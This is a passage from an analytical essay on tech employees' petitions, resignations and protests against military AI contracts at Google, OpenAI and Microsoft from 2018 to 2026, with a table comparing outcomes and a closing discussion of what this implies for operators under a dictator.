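According to press reports, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused that year to build an "air gap", a security feature that isolates a customer's computers from outside networks. Google needed it for sensitive government work, but managers postponed it. This was the closest any of the episodes came to a work stoppage, and nine people were enough because they were the ones who were supposed to build the feature.

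The Pentagon still got its drone analysis. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the work. The Pentagon could easily replace Google, even though Google may have found its own engineers hard to replace.

### OpenAI, November 2023

On Friday, 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday, hundreds of employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Soon more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

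The employees risked very little. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and said it would match their pay. Doing nothing could also have lost them money, because many were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt.

Rescuing the share sale was a public good within the company, because employees who did not sign would have been able to sell their shares too. Yet nearly all employees signed, probably because signing required almost nothing of them and colleagues could see whose name was missing. Some later told reporters that they had felt pressured to sign. Olson expected social pressure to work mainly in small groups, but a shared list of names seems to have made it work among 770 people.

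In less than a week, OpenAI's staff forced out most of the board that was formally in charge of them, which no other group in this section managed. The staff sided with a rival leader who had a rich backer, so the episode resembles a change of ruler more than a refusal of orders. It also did not restrain the use of AI, and the board they overturned had a formal duty to OpenAI's mission rather than to its investors.

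### Project Nimbus, 2024

In 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to Israeli public bodies. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract barred both companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular government entities. Google therefore could not meet its employees' demands without breaking the contract.

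In April 2024, employees who wanted Google to drop its Nimbus contract held sit-ins at offices in New York and California. Google dismissed about 50 people, or roughly 0.03 percent of its workforce. The organizers said some of those dismissed had only been nearby. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* quotes the memo that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sent to all staff afterwards. "This is a business," he wrote, and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". Google kept the contract, which it has said is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

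Microsoft reacted similarly to a campaign against its own work for the Israeli military. According to In These Times, Hossam Nasr, one of the campaign's founders, organized a vigil on the company's campus in October 2024 and lost his job the next day. But in September 2025, Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit from some of its services after The Guardian reported that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft credited the newspaper, so it is hard to tell how much the protests contributed.

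### The Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon set a deadline of 27 February, and Anthropic refused to drop the exceptions. The government cancelled Anthropic's contracts and labelled it a "supply-chain risk", a label Nolan notes it had previously applied only to foreign companies. Anthropic sued, and a judge later called the designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

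Anthropic's employees did not have to organize against their leaders, because the leaders themselves refused the Pentagon. But the refusal did not leave the Pentagon without a supplier, because OpenAI made its own deal within hours.

Before the deadline, employees of Google and OpenAI had tried to stop their companies from doing this. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on a joint letter while the Pentagon was still negotiating with both companies. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* later reported 450, almost 400 of them from Google, with about half of the signatories anonymous. In the end, close to 900 people signed, less than half a percent of the two companies' combined workforce.

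The letter's signatories described a coordination problem in which the Pentagon was making each company fear that the other would give in. HRD's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* quotes their central argument: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." But executives, not the signatories, decided whether to give in. An executive at Google could read that hundreds of OpenAI engineers opposed a deal and still expect OpenAI to sign one.

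OpenAI's staff did get some concessions afterwards. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal, other employees objected, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a legal researcher who compared the published terms thought OpenAI's contract gave some guarantee against domestic mass surveillance, while Google's gave none. But OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so unpublished clauses may weaken that guarantee.

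### Google's own contract

According to Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, the AI laboratory DeepMind sold itself to Google in 2014 on the condition that nobody would use its technology for military or intelligence purposes. In 2018 DeepMind pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Google published principles that included prohibitions on weapons and surveillance. Google removed those prohibitions in February 2025. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, helped announce the change and later said that nothing about the principles had changed.

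This is another example of the commitment problem, but here the employer made the promise. Google conceded the principles to employees who had just shown that they could cause trouble. By 2025 it was harder for employees to do that, partly because Google had learned from Maven. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over that project, told Fortune that the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

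On 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees, about 0.3 percent of the workforce, sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified military work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that they included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. According to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), the company signed a deal for such work at 4 p.m. that day.

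The new agreement extended a $200 million contract to classified networks. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* lists mission planning and weapons targeting among the possible uses there. The agreement states that the models are "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts who spoke to Nolan said this wording does not bind the Pentagon. They also said Google must adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

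Google defended the deal as support for national security. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), it said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies doing such work, and that it still shared the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper oversight. The 99.7 percent of employees who did not sign the letter were not all afraid. Some probably agreed with Google, and others had never heard of the deal, which Google did not announce internally.

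Google withdrew from bidding for a drone contract in 2026 after an internal ethics review. But Google can only reject uses it knows about, and the April agreement does not require the Pentagon to tell Google how it uses the models.

### A coalition of one

Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, spent about two months trying to prevent the agreement. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) explains why he did not attempt a mass protest. He thought that Google would hardly care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that a few people were so hard to replace that losing them would damage the business. He thought ten of them, or perhaps one, might be enough. He chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models, who had signed a pledge against autonomous weapons in 2018.

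He preferred one person to ten because a company can divide a group. If several senior people threatened to leave together, he reasoned, Pichai could offer some of them a bonus of $15 million each to stay. If a few accepted, the rest would doubt one another and the threat would collapse. By the earlier formula, if 12 people are willing to leave and ten must go to do real damage, the company has to buy off three. That would cost $45 million, much less than the contract was worth. Nobody is known to have made such an offer in this dispute.

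Turner still wanted Dean to feel that others supported him. He posted about the dispute in a DeepMind discussion channel, where one message drew more than 125 heart reactions, and then wrote privately to the people who had left them. This let him find willing supporters with little effort and little risk to anyone. Within a day or two, about 250 people from DeepMind and Google's research division had signed a petition to Dean.

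On 9 March, Dean and more than 30 other employees of Google and OpenAI signed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. Turner quotes a New York Times report that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because of the Maven protests eight years earlier, in 2018, and that the brief added to their worry that Google might back out again. The Pentagon may also have learned from the protests to prefer terms under which a supplier cannot object.

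Over lunch on 17 March, Turner suggested that Dean lead a new body to review military contracts, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner then sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language that experts in military law had praised. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment. Managers kept assuring him that Google would not sign, which gave anyone who believed them a reason to wait.

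He also asked for help outside the company. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, agreed at a conference in February to have his organization poll its members on a statement supporting Anthropic. The poll never took place. Many people wanted someone to speak out, but nearly all of them waited for others to do it.

Turner thinks Dean could have stopped the deal and probably never threatened to leave, since otherwise the contract would contain some binding limits. This inference is weak. Dean may have pushed hard in private and lost, because Google had also just seen what happened to Anthropic. The attempt does show the weakness of relying on one person. That person doesn't need to coordinate with anyone, but everything depends on their willingness to act, and they usually have a great deal to lose.

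### The resignations

Turner left on 9 June. When he wrote his account, he knew of only one other person who had left because of the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security at Google. Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reported Mayrhofer's resignation that month.

Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after the deal became public, and formally resigned on 20 October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes her objections to Google's contracts with the American and Israeli governments. She had argued with colleagues about Nimbus for months, and moderators had deleted articles she shared in internal channels if they contained the word "genocide".

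Dean left Google in August. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that several other prominent researchers left at the same time and that Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman. Turner was glad that Dean had honoured his pledge but acknowledged that no public evidence connects the departure to the Pentagon. Dean left more than three months after Google had signed.

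Resigning can weaken the group that stays. Turner had recruited eight of the 18 DeepMind employees who signed the court brief, and when he left, his colleagues lost their most active organizer. Suppose 12 of 30 operators would join a stoppage that needs ten people. If three of the 12 resign in protest and the ruler replaces them with loyal staff, the nine who remain are too few for the stoppage. A ruler may therefore be happy to let discontented operators leave, as long as they give up their access to the systems.

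Former employees can still do some things that current ones can't. Turner published a detailed account of events that Google had kept quiet. Liguori criticized the company despite a lifetime agreement not to disparage it. In November an executive told British staff that Google would not enforce that clause against people who had left. This was a real concession, but it covered only what people may say after leaving and did not extend to what Google sells.

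Other DeepMind employees tried to organize the people who stayed. In May, workers in London asked Google to recognize two unions, which would represent about 1,000 staff. They wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. The union reports that 98 percent of its voting members at DeepMind backed the bid (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Google replied that there had been no vote among employees in general. The campaigners also planned "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on products such as Gemini, which would test their importance far better than a petition does.

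### Why some succeeded

| Episode | Who acted | Share of workforce | Money at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven, 2018 | about 4,000 signed | 5% | $15 million at first | contract not renewed |
| OpenAI, 2023 | more than 700 threatened to leave | over 90% | share sale at an $86 billion valuation | chief executive reinstated |
| Google, Nimbus, 2024 | about 50 dismissed | 0.03% | $1.2 billion, shared with Amazon | contract continued |
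| Google, Pentagon, 2026 | more than 600 signed | 0.3% | $200 million contract | signed the same day |

The two successes had the highest participation, but that alone does not explain them. Only five percent of Google's workforce took part, and nearly all of them kept working. How much each employer stood to lose by conceding probably mattered as much as participation.

If losing an ordinary AI engineer costs Google $1 million (an invented figure) and a contract's whole value counts as profit, fifteen resignations would wipe out the first year of Maven, but Google could lose 200 people before the 2026 contract stopped being worthwhile. The true number is probably higher, because refusing might have brought the same retaliation that Anthropic suffered, and Google had much more government business to protect than in 2018, including a share of a $9 billion cloud contract that The Next Web mentioned.

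These sums fit Turner's belief that a few stars matter more than 100 ordinary engineers. Fortune (2026) reports that Google paid about $2.7 billion in 2024 to license technology from the start-up Character.ai, in a deal that also brought back its co-founder Noam Shazeer, a former Google researcher. Even if only a tenth of the money was for Shazeer, who left again in 2026, that was more than the Pentagon contract was worth. Ordinary engineers have meanwhile become easier to replace. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had reduced their leverage, and that automation was making it harder to push back.

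Google's staff made several different demands in 2026, whereas OpenAI's employees had all wanted one thing, which the board could grant in a day. The petition to Dean asked for limits on autonomous weapons and on surveillance of Americans. Turner later regretted protecting only Americans. The April letter, which Turner signed although he thought it set the limit in the wrong place, opposed all classified work, and the union wanted to end military use altogether. A company facing these demands can't satisfy everyone with one concession, but it can hope the moderates will settle for less than the others.

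Staff at OpenAI also had much stronger support from above. They wanted the dismissed chief executive back, and other executives campaigned with them. At Google, more than 20 directors and vice presidents signed the April letter, but Pichai wanted the deal and Hassabis defended working with governments.

Outside jobs helped OpenAI's staff because Microsoft offered to hire all of them together. Leading researchers at Google could also find work elsewhere, but only individually, which makes it easier to leave than to stay and fight. Most of the obvious employers had also accepted the Pentagon's terms. AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) mentions agreements with Google and six other AI companies, so a researcher who left Google in protest might end up building models for the same customer. Turner declined an approach from OpenAI and was unemployed when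 he wrote his account.

Secrecy gave opponents of the 2026 deal less time to organize. In 2018 the contract was already running, and employees had months before it expired to press Google not to renew it. In 2026 they had to oppose a deal without knowing its terms or when it would be signed. Turner learned of the signing from a group chat shortly before midnight. Once the models run on isolated military computers, Google's engineers probably cannot see how they are used, so they will not know when there is something to refuse.

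### What a dictator's operators would lack

These employees all live under the rule of law. They can resign, talk to journalists, join a union and sue, and most risk nothing worse than losing a well-paid job. Operators under a dictator may risk prison or death for sending the messages that Turner sent to his colleagues. The successes depended heavily on open lists of names, newspapers and other employers, so they are weak evidence of what such operators could achieve. The failures are more informative, because if more than 600 people with legal protection could not delay a contract by a day, a petition from people with none is unlikely to do better.

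But these failures involved petitions and scattered resignations, so they aren't evidence about stoppages. The opponents at Google in 2026 didn't shut down any systems, and most of the signatories had no part in running the Pentagon's. By stopping work, thirty operators who keep a ruler's drones in the air could do immediate damage that 600 Google employees could not. The nine engineers of 2018 are a better comparison, although they were delaying a new feature that nobody's safety immediately depended on.

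OpenAI's staff had the advantage of Microsoft's promise to employ them all. A general or a foreign government could promise operators the same if they changed sides. The operators would still need a way to learn that almost everyone had accepted before the ruler learned that anyone had, whereas at OpenAI everyone, including the board, could see the list of names.
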